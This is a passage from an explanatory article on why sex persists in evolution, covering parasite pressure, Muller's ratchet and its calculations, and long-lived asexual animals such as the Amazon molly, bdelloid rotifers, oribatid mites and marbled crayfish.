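Biologists are also less sure how the penalty works than that it exists. The matching model needs a precise fit between host and parasite genotypes, and *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction* (2026) explains that environmental change may disrupt this fit. If a warm summer changes which parasites can infect which hosts, parasites may lose the ability to infect a common clone before they have reduced its numbers. Genetic studies have also found more complicated patterns than simple matching between genotypes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *What makes the Red Queen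 tick?* describes an experiment in which *C. elegans* evolved through changes in different parts of its genome at different times, while its bacterial parasite evolved through changes in how common certain mobile pieces of DNA were. In another experiment, reviewed in *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, coevolution reduced the pathogen's diversity within each population and increased recombination in the pathogen but not in the worm.

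The claim that parasites maintain sex has lost support since the early 1990s, when *Parasites and sex* (1992) found "strong empirical evidence" that they help to do so. The evidence from the mud snails remains good, because their parasitic worms are common and devastating and sexual snails persist mainly where the worms are. Few other species have been studied as thoroughly, and for most species nobody knows whether parasites do enough damage to make sex worth the burden of producing males. The Red Queen is probably part of the reason sex persists, and in some species perhaps the main part.

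More recent work has turned to how long the cycles last. The Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Dieter Ebert, Dr. phil., Permanent Fellow (2015–2025)* describes a project by the *Daphnia* biologist Dieter Ebert to compare evidence gathered over days, decades, ten thousand years and millions of years, and to check whether one model can explain it all. Ebert's 2025 review, *The Red Queen and the Timescale of Antagonistic Coevolution*, treats parasites as a source of selection for genetic diversity.

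STIAS's *Understanding coevolution across time* (2024) reports a seminar that year in which Ebert said the evidence so far supported the predictions of coevolutionary models. Ebert also argued that cycles and arms races can operate in the same animal, though not on the same gene. Ebert's group had expected resistance in *Daphnia* to vary with geography, as body size and salt tolerance do, but found resistant and susceptible populations spread evenly across the regions they sampled. This would make sense if each pond's cycle were out of step with its neighbours', so that a clone declining in one pond could be thriving in the next.

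## The Amazon molly and the slow build-up of harmful mutations

A clone that stays ahead of its parasites can still be harmed by errors in its own DNA. A computer can copy a file perfectly, but cells sometimes make mistakes when they copy DNA, and most of the mistakes that have any effect are harmful. Howard and Lively's simulations assumed that a clone cannot get rid of these harmful mutations. If so, even a clone without enemies should slowly decline. Biologists have tested this prediction on the Amazon molly, an all-female fish that by one estimate should have died out tens of thousands of years ago.

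### Muller's ratchet

In a clonal population, some animals may carry no harmful mutations, some one, some two and so on. A mother with two mutations passes both to all her daughters, and now and then a daughter gains a third. A later mutation could reverse an earlier one, but it would have to restore the original letter at the same place in the DNA, which happens so rarely that most models ignore it. The mutation-free animals raise slightly more young than the rest, but in every generation some of those young gain a mutation. If the mutation-free class is small, it can disappear by chance. From then on the best animals in the population carry one mutation, and they pass it to all their daughters. In time the population loses the one-mutation class in the same way.

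The American geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964. Biologists call it Muller's ratchet, after a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction, and they call each loss of the least-mutated class a click.

Sexual reproduction can undo a click of the ratchet. Suppose two parents each carry one harmful mutation, in different genes, alongside a sound copy of the affected gene. Each parent passes its mutation to half of its young, so a quarter of the young inherit neither. According to calculations in *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation*, a study of plants that reproduce mostly without sex, a recombination rate of only 6 per cent restores the least-mutated class within a single generation cycle.

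In 1978 John Haigh worked out how large the least-mutated class should be, on average, in a population without recombination:

n₀ = N e^(−U/s)

Here n₀ is the number of individuals in the least-mutated class, N is the size of the population, and U is the average number of new harmful mutations per newborn. Each mutation reduces its carrier's reproduction by a fraction s, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Haigh assumed that all mutations do equal harm, so an animal with k of them reproduces (1 − s)^k times as much as an animal with none.

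In a population of 10,000 clonal animals where each harmful mutation reduces reproduction by 2 per cent, s is 0.02. If there is one new harmful mutation for every ten newborns, U is 0.1 and U/s is 5, and the formula gives a class of about 67 animals. If mutations are twice as frequent, U/s is 10 and the expected size of the class is 0.45. A class that small is soon lost, so the ratchet turns fast. A class of 67 at the higher mutation rate would require a population 148 times as large, or about 1.5 million animals.

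*How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007) reports Haigh's finding that the time between clicks grows roughly in proportion to n₀ when the class has between 1 and 25 members. For larger classes, the time also depends on s, the harm each mutation does. Clicks become extremely rare only when n₀ multiplied by s is well above one, as Neher and Shraiman (2012) explain in *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*. For the class of 67 the product is about 1.3, so the ratchet slows but does not stop. A rule of thumb from Etheridge and colleagues implies that, with U at 0.1, this population would have to exceed about 220,000 animals before the clicks almost ceased.

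Neher and Shraiman also show why the best class is so fragile. It maintains its size only because its members are fitter than average. When chance reduces their number, the population's average fitness does not fall at once, because most of the population descends from the best animals of earlier generations. It takes roughly 1/s generations, or 50 in this example, for the average to fall and give the survivors a larger relative advantage, and the class may have disappeared by then.

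Mutations of moderate effect do the most damage. If each mutation reduced reproduction by 10 per cent instead of 2, the best class would have about 1,350 members even with U at 0.2, and the ratchet would hardly move. Mutations with almost no effect build up quickly, but only an enormous number of them can weaken an animal.

In the early 1990s Michael Lynch and colleagues worked out that the decline should end in what they called a mutational meltdown. While females produce many more young than the habitat can support, a loss of fertility does not reduce the population, because fewer young die from crowding. Once the average female can no longer replace herself, the population falls. By Haigh's formula, with U at 0.1, a fall from 10,000 animals to 1,000 shrinks the best class from 67 to 7. Clicks then come faster, and each one lowers fertility further, so the population shrinks until it dies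 out.

### A fish past its predicted extinction

The Amazon molly, *Poecilia formosa*, is three to seven centimetres long and is named after the women warriors of Greek myth, not the river. It lives between the Nueces River in Texas and the mouth of the Tuxpan River in Mexico. In 1932 it became the first vertebrate known to reproduce clonally. *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species* (Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) traces all Amazon mollies to a single cross between a female Atlantic molly and a male sailfin molly near Tampico at least 100,000 years ago.

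When an Amazon molly makes eggs, her chromosomes begin the steps that normally lead to recombination but never pair up, according to *Achiasmatic meiosis in the unisexual Amazon molly, Poecilia formosa*. Each egg therefore keeps both of the mother's sets of chromosomes. It still needs sperm to start developing, so she mates with a male of one of the parent species, and the egg normally discards the sperm's DNA. She therefore has to live alongside sexual relatives, and she competes with them for food. Her offspring are all daughters and clones of her.

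Loewe and Lamatsch (2008), in *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, made the first detailed estimate of how long the Amazon molly should last. They assumed that an undamaged female could leave up to 500 young in a generation, and counted the lineage as extinct once mutations had cut that number below one. If each click of the ratchet reduces reproduction by 2 per cent, this takes about 308 clicks. They estimated the time between clicks with mathematical approximations and with 24,251 simulations, which used nearly 15 years of computing time on volunteers' computers. Since nobody had measured the fish's harmful mutation rate directly, they ran the calculation for a range of values.

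| New harmful mutations per fish per generation (U) | Shortest predicted time to extinction | Loss of reproduction per mutation (s) that gives this time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 3 million years | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | about 200,000 years | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | about 50,000 years | 0.5–1% |
| 0.5 | about 5,000 years | 0.5–5% |
| 1 | about 300 years | 10% |

Their best estimate of U, 0.4, implies extinction within a few thousand years, but they put the fish's age at 40,000 to 100,000 years. Even a population of ten million females could not hold back the ratchet at such mutation rates. They assumed one generation a year, but later researchers put the generation time at three to four months, which would make the predicted extinction three or four times sooner.

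Yet the fish seems healthy. Loewe and Lamatsch found that females carried about as many embryos as Atlantic mollies. In 2018 the team that first sequenced the genome found few signs of decay and slightly fewer disabled genes than in the parent species. Because the fish is a hybrid, its two copies of a gene differ about ten times as often as they do in either parent species. A sound copy from one parent may therefore make up for a faulty copy from the other, although Loewe and Lamatsch had found that allowing for such masking did not remove the paradox.

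The same researchers found that genes for making sperm and male organs were undamaged. An all-female fish has no obvious use for these genes, and selection does not protect unused genes. Either the genes also do some other job, or harmful mutations are rarer in this fish than Loewe and Lamatsch assumed. If U, the rate of harmful mutations, were only 0.05, there would be little to explain.

Some fish also carry fragments of a male's DNA that the egg failed to discard, and these fragments might replace damaged genes. The 2018 team found them in roughly a quarter of their fish, where they made up as much as about one per cent of the genome. Adding this supply of fresh genes to the calculation raised the predicted survival time only slightly.

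### Gene conversion

In gene conversion, a cell copies a stretch of one chromosome over the matching stretch of its partner. This can happen when the partner's DNA breaks and the cell repairs it using the first chromosome as a template.

Suppose a mutation has damaged one of a fish's two copies of a gene. If the sound copy overwrites the damaged one, the daughter carries fewer mutations than her mother, which the simple ratchet model does not allow. If the damaged copy overwrites the sound one, the daughter has two bad copies and will probably do worse than her sisters. Selection can then favour the repaired daughters and remove the others. This process cannot repair a gene once both copies have the same damage.

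Ricemeyer and colleagues looked for this process by comparing the genomes of 19 Amazon mollies with those of the parent species. They first reconstructed the ancestral sequences to tell which variants were new. The Amazon molly had gained mutations faster than its sexual relatives. In the half of its genome that came from the sailfin molly, it had 1.31 changes per thousand letters of DNA, against 0.87 in the sailfin molly. The difference was smaller in the half from the Atlantic molly, 2.37 against 2.21. If selection had become weak, a larger proportion of the Amazon molly's changes should have altered proteins, but the proportion was no larger than in the parent species.

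Conversion had affected about 6 per cent of each fish's genome. The team identified 195,406 places where it had acted on a recent mutation. It had restored the original version in 178,605 of them and spread the new one in 16,801, a ratio of 10.6 to one. Selection among daughters explains both this imbalance and why conversion most often removed the mutations that wreck a protein. A bias in the direction cells copy might explain the imbalance, but would not by itself explain which mutations were removed most often.

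LMU Munich's *How does a clonal fish avoid extinction?* (2026) overstates its case in calling the riddle solved. Kopčak and Hartfield (2026), in *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion*, simulated clonal populations with different rates of gene conversion. Harmful mutations stopped building up when the conversion rate reached about 4 in 100,000 per site per generation, and strong purging of them required a rate ten times higher. Measured rates in various organisms mostly lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The Amazon molly's rate looks low too. If conversion has altered 6 per cent of its genome in 100,000 years, at one generation a year, the rate is about 6 in 10 million.

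That figure is probably too low, because fish that received two bad copies left few descendants to sequence. Kopčak and Hartfield also simulated only 5,000 individuals in most runs, and conversion seemed to work better in their larger populations, where selection has more animals to act on. Loewe and Lamatsch used a population size of 316,000 for the fish. Gene conversion clearly removes harmful mutations from the Amazon molly, but nobody has yet shown that it removes them fast enough to explain the fish's survival without a lower mutation rate as well.

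### Viruses, bacteria, insects and lizards

Experimenters can speed up the ratchet by repeatedly shrinking a population to one individual. In 1990 Lin Chao did this with an RNA virus that infects bacteria and copies its genes with many errors. He grew 20 separate lines, starting each new generation of colonies from a single virus. After 40 rounds the viruses had lost about 22 per cent of their fitness on average.

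In 1996, Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes published a similar experiment on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, which copies its DNA much more accurately. They kept 444 lines for about 1,700 generations, repeatedly reducing each to a single cell. By the end, only about one per cent of the lines grew measurably more slowly, but none grew faster. Both experiments confirm that a clone decays when selection has almost no variation to act on. They are weaker evidence about large populations, in which Haigh's best class may have thousands of members.

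Several species of *Timema*, a genus of stick insects from western North America, have independently lost sexual reproduction, and each has a close sexual relative. In 2018 Jens Bast and colleagues compared active genes in five such pairs and found that the asexual species had accumulated more harmful mutations. In 2022 Kamil Jaron and colleagues published full genomes for five pairs. They found that selection had been less effective at spreading helpful mutations in the asexual species, and that many asexual populations were almost genetically uniform. Because the same differences appeared in separate pairs, the loss of sex is a more likely cause than a peculiarity of one species.

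In the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, gene conversion seems to do harm. Some lineages of this species have lost sex entirely, and in 2013 Abraham Tucker and colleagues compared the genomes of sexual and asexual animals. They concluded that the main burden on the clones was harmful variants inherited from their sexual ancestors, rather than new mutations. Each inherited variant had been masked by a working copy, and gene conversion and deletions were removing the working copies faster than new mutations arose.

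This need not contradict the evidence from the Amazon molly. Gene conversion exposes hidden mutations before selection can remove them, so a young clone may suffer, while an old one consists of the lines that survived. Selection also requires enough sister lines, and a water flea clone only a few decades old may not have had time to produce them.

Müller, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate*, studied a clonal whiptail lizard that arose from a single cross about 360,000 years ago. They compared 579 genes active in the liver with the same genes in the lizard's parent species. The proportion of mutations that altered a protein differed significantly between the clonal and sexual lizards in 102 genes, and was higher in the clonal lizard in 84 of them.

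The team then simulated an asexual population that was simply smaller than its sexual relatives and found a similar excess. The excess disappeared when they made all the populations the same size, so small numbers alone could explain the result. But asexuality can itself reduce the number of animals that effectively contribute to later generations, because selection against one bad mutation also removes everything else in that genome. The lizard has survived with a heavier load of mutations for more than three times the Amazon molly's minimum age, so a measurable build-up does not mean that extinction is near.

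### Why most asexual lineages are young

Large groups of related species that all reproduce without sex are rare, though there would be many if asexual lineages lasted and branched as well as sexual ones. Most asexual animals are single species or small clusters whose closest relatives are sexual. Clonal reproduction has appeared independently in nine families of lizards and snakes, yet Müller and colleagues report that less than one per cent of lizard and snake species are clonal. Animals seem to lose sex fairly often, but the resulting lineages seldom last long enough to produce many species.

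Muller's ratchet would produce this pattern, but so would slower adaptation. Suppose two females in a population each gain a different helpful mutation. In a sexual population, their descendants can mate and combine the two. In a clonal population, the two lines compete, and if one replaces the other, the lost mutation has to arise again in the surviving line. A clone might therefore avoid a build-up of harmful mutations and still lose to sexual relatives when the climate or a competitor changes. Jaron's stick insect study shows that clonal species do adapt more slowly in nature, but not that this has driven any species to extinction.

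Parasites could also cut a clone's life short, but the evidence does not favour this explanation for the Amazon molly. Loewe and Lamatsch cite field data showing that it carries about as many parasites as its sexual relatives.

Clones can be young even without genetic decay. Karel Janko and colleagues argued in 2008 that if sexual populations keep producing new clones and the habitat can hold only a limited number, new clones will displace old ones by chance. Suppose a habitat holds 100 equally fit clones, and each year a new one replaces one of them at random. The average clone then lasts 100 years, and only about one in 23,000 lasts 1,000 years. Water fleas fit this account well because their asexual lineages still produce some males, which can pass the loss of sex to the daughters of sexual females and so start new clones.

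The account cannot apply to the Amazon molly in the same way. Researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to recreate the fish by crossing its parent species in the laboratory, and the genetic evidence points to a single origin. With no new clones to displace it, an old clone could persist. The 2018 genome team suggested that clonal vertebrates are rare because so few crosses produce a working clone, rather than because clones do badly once they exist.

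Amazon mollies also face a danger unrelated to their genes. They need sperm from males of related sexual species to reproduce, so if they multiplied until they crowded those species out, they would die out too.

Surviving clones are also a biased sample. Loewe and Lamatsch point out that today's Amazon molly may be only the latest of several such clones, and that the earlier ones may have died out without leaving a trace. One long-lived clone cannot show how long clones usually last. The survival of a few groups is much harder to explain by luck, especially that of the bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that seem to have lived without ordinary sex for tens of millions of years.

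## Bdelloid rotifers, darwinulid ostracods and life without sex

Bdelloid rotifers are animals less than half a millimetre long that live in fresh water and in the film of water on moss and lichen. Biologists have described more than 460 species, and nobody has confirmed a male in any of them. Their common ancestor lived at least 50 million years ago. If that ancestor was already asexual, bdelloids have survived without sex hundreds of times longer than the Amazon molly has so far.

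In 1986 Maynard Smith called bdelloids a scandal, because theories about the benefits of sex imply that they should have died out. Olivia Judson and Benjamin Normark took up the word in *Ancient asexual scandals* (1996), which covers lineages thought to have lived without sex for millions of years. Other candidates include the darwinulid ostracods, a family of tiny freshwater crustaceans, and some oribatid mites, which live in soil. Bdelloids are the largest group of animals without known males, and seem to have formed new species without sex. *Independently Evolving Species in Asexual Bdelloid Rotifers* (Fontaneto, Herniou and colleagues, 2007) reports well-separated genetic groups within one genus, although one might expect clonal animals to vary continuously.

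### Three centuries without a male

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered bdelloids in the 1670s, and by 1886 the naturalists Hudson and Gosse thought it strange that nobody had seen a male. Biologists have since examined hundreds of thousands of individuals. *Recombination in bdelloid rotifer genomes* (Wilson, Pieszko and colleagues, 2024) describes only one possible sighting of a male. In 1923, the biologist Carl Wesenberg-Lund noticed two animals that resembled the males of a related group, the monogonont rotifers, but the sample also contained monogononts.

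If biologists had examined 300,000 bdelloids picked at random and found no males, they could be 95 per cent confident that males made up less than one in 100,000. Real samples are not random, and males might appear only briefly or in unusual conditions. But biologists have described the males of monogonont rotifers thoroughly over the same period and in overlapping habitats, so any bdelloid males must be much rarer or harder to recognise.

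Geneticists have looked for more direct evidence that bdelloids have no sex. In a clone that never recombines, the two copies of each gene should collect different mutations and slowly grow apart, which is called the Meselson effect after the geneticist Matthew Meselson. In 2000 David Mark Welch and Meselson seemed to have found it in bdelloids, but later work showed that the very different copies came from an ancient genome doubling or a cross between species, and that each had a closely matching partner. The first full bdelloid genome, published in 2013, seemed to have chromosomes too rearranged to pair up, but better sequencing showed six ordinary pairs. The main evidence is therefore still that no males have been found.

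### Signs of exchange between individuals

Vakhrusheva, Mnatsakanova and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic signatures of recombination in a natural population of the bdelloid rotifer*, looked for traces of sex in the DNA of *Adineta vaga*. They collected 11 rotifers from two regions of Russia, raised a clone from each and sequenced its genome. Most of their tests used eight closely related animals.

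One test measured the proportions of genotypes. If half the copies of a gene in a population are variant A and half are variant B, random mating makes about a quarter of the animals AA, half AB and a quarter BB. In an old clonal population whose gene copies have diverged, AB mothers have only AB daughters, so almost every animal should be AB. Geneticists express the difference as a number that is 0 under random mating and −1 when every animal is AB. The rotifers' average was −0.03.

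The team also looked at places in the genome where the population had three variants, A, B and C. Exchange between individuals easily produces all three mixed genotypes, AB, AC and BC. A strictly clonal population needs an extra mutation at the same place to have all three, which should rarely happen. The team expected about 84 places with all three genotypes if there were no exchange, and found 1,839.

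Finally, they compared the two copies of each stretch of DNA that a rotifer carried. A clonal mother passes both copies on together, so the closest relatives of both should normally be in the same other animal. In 52 of the 303 stretches, at least one rotifer had one copy whose closest relative was in a second animal and another whose closest relative was in a third, as would be expected if the rotifer had inherited DNA from two families.

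In 2022, Laine, Sackton and Meselson reported a simpler pattern in another species, *Macrotrachela quadricornifera*. Two individuals matched across 315 of 622 regions of the genome and differed more in the rest. Laine and colleagues attributed this to recent sex. Half-sisters in a sexual species would also share a copy in about half of their regions.

Wilson and colleagues are not yet convinced by either study. Both analysed less than a tenth of the genome. Because chromosomes recombine within a clonal line, a single stretch of DNA can also contain pieces with different histories, and a family tree drawn from the whole stretch can suggest exchange that never took place. Earlier claims have failed, including a report of DNA passing between *Adineta* individuals that turned out to reflect contamination between samples. Vakhrusheva and colleagues checked for contamination, which should have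 concentrated the rarest mixed genotypes in a few samples, and found them spread almost evenly among all eight.

The missing males are harder to reconcile with frequent sex. In the Russian team's simulations, populations resembled the real one if at least 1 per cent of births were sexual. If males made up only one in 100,000 animals, each would have to father about 1,000 young to produce that many births. But the simulated population had only 2,500 animals, and the result depends mainly on the number of sexual births in each generation, which was about 25 at that rate. In a population of a million, 25 births would be a much smaller share, and each male would need to father only two or three young.

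Bdelloids might instead exchange genes without males, for example by taking up loose DNA from their surroundings. Nobody has yet made them do this in the laboratory. Such exchange should leave small patches of shared DNA, whereas the two *Macrotrachela* individuals matched across half of the regions surveyed.

### Recombination without a partner

Recent experiments show that a bdelloid can reshuffle her genes on her own. In *Transgenerational chromosome repair in the asexual bdelloid rotifer Adineta vaga*, Houtain, Llirós Dupré and colleagues (2026) bred 22 lines from one ancestor, keeping a single hatchling per line in each generation to limit selection. Half of the lines stayed wet for about 128 generations, and the others dried out four times during about 83. By the end, the average line had lost 4.2 per cent of the differences between its two sets of chromosomes. The pattern suggested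 that the chromosomes pair while an egg forms, then swap pieces or copy from each other by gene conversion.

This explains why the two copies of a gene have not grown far apart, but at the rate in the wet lines, it would also remove half of their differences in about 2,100 generations, or some 30 years of continuous breeding in the laboratory. New mutations create differences thousands of times more slowly. Yet in the wild rotifers that Vakhrusheva's team sequenced, the two copies still differed at 0.6 to 2 per cent of positions. Houtain and colleagues think natural selection removes lines that lose too much variation. Occasional genetic exchange between individuals would restore lost variation.

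Vakhrusheva's team had calculated that gene conversion could give a clonal population the genotype proportions of a randomly mating one only if its rate was close to 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. The rate measured in the laboratory meets that condition only if N is about 1,500. That seems low for animals that can live in their hundreds on a coin-sized patch of moss, though the effective size of a clonal population can be far smaller than the number of animals in it. If N is much larger, gene conversion should have left too few mixed genotypes to match random mating, unless selection favoured them. The measured rate therefore strengthens the case for genetic exchange but does not prove it.

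The rotifers also use their paired chromosomes to repair DNA damage. Houtain's team exposed some animals to 500 gray of proton radiation, roughly a hundred times the dose that would kill a person and enough to cause an estimated 440 breaks in each genome. Some mothers passed broken chromosomes to their descendants, which gradually filled the gaps by copying the intact partner. In one line with eight large gaps, the two smallest had closed completely after six more months of breeding. Stretches missing from both copies were not repaired because there was no template.

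### Drying out and blowing away

More than 60 species of fungi and oomycetes attack bdelloids, and some can wipe out a laboratory population in weeks. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts that these parasites will adapt to any common clone. In *Anciently asexual bdelloid rotifers escape lethal fungal parasites by drying up*, Wilson and Sherman (2010) showed that rotifers can escape one of these parasites.

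Most bdelloids can lose nearly all their water, shrink into a ball and revive when they get wet again, even after several years. Wilson and Sherman infected populations of *Habrotrocha elusa* with a fungus that attacks only bdelloids. According to Science News, the fungus killed every animal within two weeks in populations that stayed wet. A week or two of drying helped little, because the fungus often survived too. But 60 per cent of populations were free of it after three weeks of drying, 85 per cent after four and 90.5 per cent after five.

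Wind sped up the rotifers' escape from the fungus. The researchers put dried, heavily infected rotifers in a chamber with a light breeze, placed 24 empty dishes 30 to 40 centimetres away, and added water a week later. Rotifers founded new populations in 17 dishes, 10 of which had no fungus (Yong, 2010, *Rotifers find answer to parasites by blowing on the wind*). In nature, dried rotifers sometimes drift for hundreds of miles (Ramanujan, 2010, *Rotifers avoid sex for millions of years by blowing away*). Banana companies carried Panama disease to new land inside their planting material, but a drifting rotifer often leaves its parasite behind, so each new patch can give it another period of enemy release.

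Bdelloids also escape disease outdoors. Researchers at Imperial College London studied them in moss on tree trunks, where a fungal disease had spread after a damp summer. Levey, in *Study sheds new light on sexless creature*, reports that the very dry March and April of 2011 destroyed almost all of the fungus, while the rotifers revived in good health. Rotifers caught in wind traps, or living in moss higher up the trees, had almost no disease.

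A parasite can adapt to a common clone only if it keeps encountering that clone, so regular escape from parasites should weaken the pressure that makes rare genotypes valuable. But some bdelloids live permanently in water and cannot survive drying, and nobody has found males in those species either. Hespeels and colleagues concluded in 2023 that tolerance of drying is an ancestral trait of the group, which suggests that these species lost it. Meselson told Science News that rotifers might still have sex very rarely, and that drying might help them go without it for long periods.

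### Genes from bacteria, fungi and plants

About a tenth of bdelloid genes seem to have come from bacteria, fungi, plants and other organisms outside the animal kingdom, through a process called horizontal gene transfer. That is roughly ten times the share in most other animals. Some of these genes help repair DNA. *Horizontal acquisition of a DNA ligase improves DNA damage tolerance in eukaryotes* describes one that encodes a bacterial type of DNA-joining enzyme. The gene occurs in every bdelloid genome sequenced so far and becomes much more active after irradiation.

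Nowell, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Bdelloid rotifers deploy horizontally acquired biosynthetic genes against a fungal pathogen*, tested whether genes acquired from other organisms also help against disease. They exposed small groups of two related species to spores of a lethal fungus, which killed 18 per cent of *Adineta ricciae* and 71 per cent of *A. vaga* within three days. They also measured which genes became more active 7 and 24 hours after exposure, compared with rotifers that had swallowed dead spores.

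Borrowed genes made up about 11.5 per cent of each genome but 23 to 32 per cent of the genes that became much more active during infection. Their share of such genes was only 14 to 15 per cent when *A. vaga* dried out or recovered from drying, so the response seems partly specific to infection. The resistant species also sharply increased the activity of 11 genes resembling those that bacteria use to make antibiotics, while the susceptible species did so for only two.

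Researchers cannot yet switch off individual genes in bdelloids, so nobody has shown that these 11 genes cause the resistance or identified exactly what they produce. The two species may also differ in other defences.

Gene borrowing is also too slow to replace sex. Bdelloids gain roughly one foreign gene every 100,000 years, while a parasite can adapt to a common host genotype within a few years. Of the 372 borrowed genes that became more active in *A. ricciae* after a day, 351 have counterparts in distantly related bdelloids, so bdelloid ancestors acquired them millions of years ago. Bdelloids might change faster by rearranging the genes they already have. *A. ricciae* seems to carry at least six copies of one antibiotic-like gene cluster, and *A. vaga* has two.

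Biologists once thought that drying explained how bdelloids acquired foreign genes, since it breaks DNA and foreign fragments might be incorporated during repair. But species that cannot survive drying have gained foreign genes of their own, and drying alone is unlikely to explain the unusual features of bdelloid genomes, according to *DNA and RNA Damage, Protection, and Repair in Desiccation-Tolerant Metazoans* (2026).

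### The darwinulid fossil record

Rotifers have soft bodies and leave few fossils. Ostracods live inside a hinged shell that fossilises well, and female darwinulids brood their young inside it, so palaeontologists can look for shells that might have belonged to males.

According to *Cryptic Species in Putative Ancient Asexual Darwinulids (Crustacea, Ostracoda)*, more than 200 species of darwinulids and their close relatives lived in the Palaeozoic era, and most died out in the mass extinction about 250 million years ago. Only one family survived, with a few species. *A Survey of Transposon Landscapes in the Putative Ancient Asexual Ostracod* reports about 30 living species and estimates that *Darwinula stevensoni* has gone without sex for 25 million years, and the whole family for up to 200 million. Darwinulids have lasted much longer than most clones, but they have not diversified as bdelloids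 have, and nobody knows why.

One proposed explanation for their survival is that they copy DNA unusually accurately. In 1998 Isa Schön and colleagues reported very little genetic variation in *D. stevensoni* and suggested that its DNA changes slowly. A low mutation rate would greatly slow Muller's ratchet. In the earlier example of 10,000 animals, cutting the number of new harmful mutations per newborn from 0.1 to 0.01 would increase the least-mutated class from 67 animals to about 6,000. But low variation does not prove that mutations are rare, because gene conversion can remove differences between gene copies, and a clone that has recently spread will also be uniform.

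In 2006 Robin Smith, Takahiro Kamiya and David Horne reported living males of a darwinulid species in Japan. At least one species can therefore still produce males, but they may not fertilise eggs, since some asexual animals occasionally produce males that play no part in reproduction. If the Japanese males do reproduce, the family's common ancestor was probably sexual, and the other species must have lost sex separately and later. The figure of 200 million years would then be wrong, but the estimate for *D. stevensoni* could still be right because it rests on that species' own fossils.

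In ostracods generally, a lack of known males is weak evidence that a species is asexual. *Sexual conflict as a constraint on asexual reproduction* points out that biologists often call a species asexual only because nobody has found a male, and seldom do breeding experiments to check. Some ostracods thought to be asexual turned out to have males.

### Oribatid mites and rare sex

The strongest genetic evidence for long-term asexuality now comes from oribatid mites. *Using Population Genetic Theory and DNA Sequences for Species Detection and Identification* cites 85-million-year-old amber fossils from one asexual family and a molecular estimate that the family arose about 110 million years ago. Neither date shows that the family's early members were asexual.

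Brandt, Tran Van and colleagues (*Haplotype divergence supports long-term asexuality in the oribatid mite Oppiella nova*, 2021) found the Meselson effect, which geneticists had looked for in bdelloids. In *O. nova*, the two copies of a gene within one mite tended to differ more than copies from separate populations did. A sexual relative showed the reverse. Regular sex would have mixed the two sets of copies, so they had probably been evolving separately for a long time.

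The mites' genomes do not seem to be decaying either. *Effective purifying selection in ancient asexual oribatid mites* compared three asexual species with three sexual ones and found that selection removed harmful mutations more effectively in the asexual species. Studies of asexual stick insects found the opposite. The mites' large populations might explain the difference, but the paper did not test this.

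Rare sex has also been found in other animals that seemed to have none. Wilson and colleagues cite genetic evidence that occasional males contribute to reproduction in supposedly asexual stick insects and brine shrimp. *Rare sex punctuates strict asexual reproduction in the clonal raider ant* (2026) reports a similar exception in an ant. Rare sex may bring most of the benefits of recombination while almost every mother still avoids putting resources into sons.

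The long-lived groups therefore do not show that a lineage can last for tens of millions of years as a set of unchanging copies. Bdelloids recombine within their own lines, repair severe damage, carry defence genes acquired from other organisms and often escape their parasites, and they may also exchange genes with each other. *O. nova* probably does not exchange genes, but its lines still vary and selection still acts on them. Nobody knows which of these features are essential to long survival, because there are few ancient asexuals to compare.

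Wilson and colleagues recommend sequencing whole chromosomes from more wild bdelloid populations and comparing them with simulations of strict cloning, rare sex and other kinds of genetic exchange. Long shared stretches across the whole genome would point to sex, while short scattered ones would suggest that the animals take up loose DNA.

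## Marbled crayfish and other clones that thrive

Bdelloid rotifers and asexual mites have had millions of years to diversify. The marbled crayfish, *Procambarus virginalis*, has existed for about forty years, and its members are still almost exact copies of one another. Yet *Dnmt1 mediates epigenetic restriction of invasive traits in clonal crayfish* (Diaz-Larrosa, Carneiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the species has stable populations in more than twenty countries. This suggests that uniformity does not reliably lead to collapse.

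### From an aquarium to twenty countries

Aquarium keepers in Germany had marbled crayfish by 1995. The animals are all female, and their eggs develop without sperm. *Biological Synopsis of the Marbled Crayfish (Procambarus virginalis)* (Van Mierlo, Crew and colleagues, 2025) traces their likely origin to two slough crayfish that mated between 1986 and 1990, probably in captivity. Slough crayfish come from Florida and southern Georgia and reproduce sexually. One parent's egg or sperm carried two sets of chromosomes instead of one, perhaps because heat or cold during transport or storage had disturbed its formation. The daughter therefore had three sets, and every marbled crayfish descends from her. Male slough crayfish will still mate with marbled crayfish but never father the young, according to The New York Times (2018).

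In 2018 the biologist Frank Lyko's team published a draft of the marbled crayfish's genome. It also compared 11 animals from German lakes, Madagascar, pet shops and laboratories, and found only 416 single-letter differences in their DNA. No animal had more than four that changed a protein. Two of the three chromosome sets are almost identical, but the third differs noticeably. Each animal therefore carries two versions of many genes, though all the animals carry the same two. As in the Amazon molly, a working copy of a gene can make up for a damaged one.

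The marbled crayfish lineage is too young to show whether it can withstand Muller's ratchet. A female takes at least 110 days to lay her first eggs, so the lineage has had at most about 130 generations. The best estimate for the Amazon molly implied a decline over several thousand generations.

A single marbled crayfish can found a population. A clutch contains from about 50 to more than 500 eggs. If each female left ten daughters that bred, one released pet would have a million descendants in the sixth generation. Researchers first found the species in the wild in 2003, in a pool near the Rhine. Most populations probably began when people released unwanted pets.

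The crayfish has spread furthest in Madagascar. Market traders in the capital, Antananarivo, were selling it by 2005. Lyko's team estimated that the area it occupied grew from about 1,000 square kilometres in 2007 to more than 100,000 in 2017, roughly a sixth of the island. On average, the area doubled about every eighteen months. By 2017 millions lived in lakes, swamps and rice fields, and people had helped to spread them.

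The first known wild breeding population of marbled crayfish in North America lives in a pond in Burlington, Ontario. Public agencies and researchers drained the pond in the winters of 2022, 2023 and 2024, but were still trying to eradicate the crayfish in November 2025.

### One genotype in many conditions

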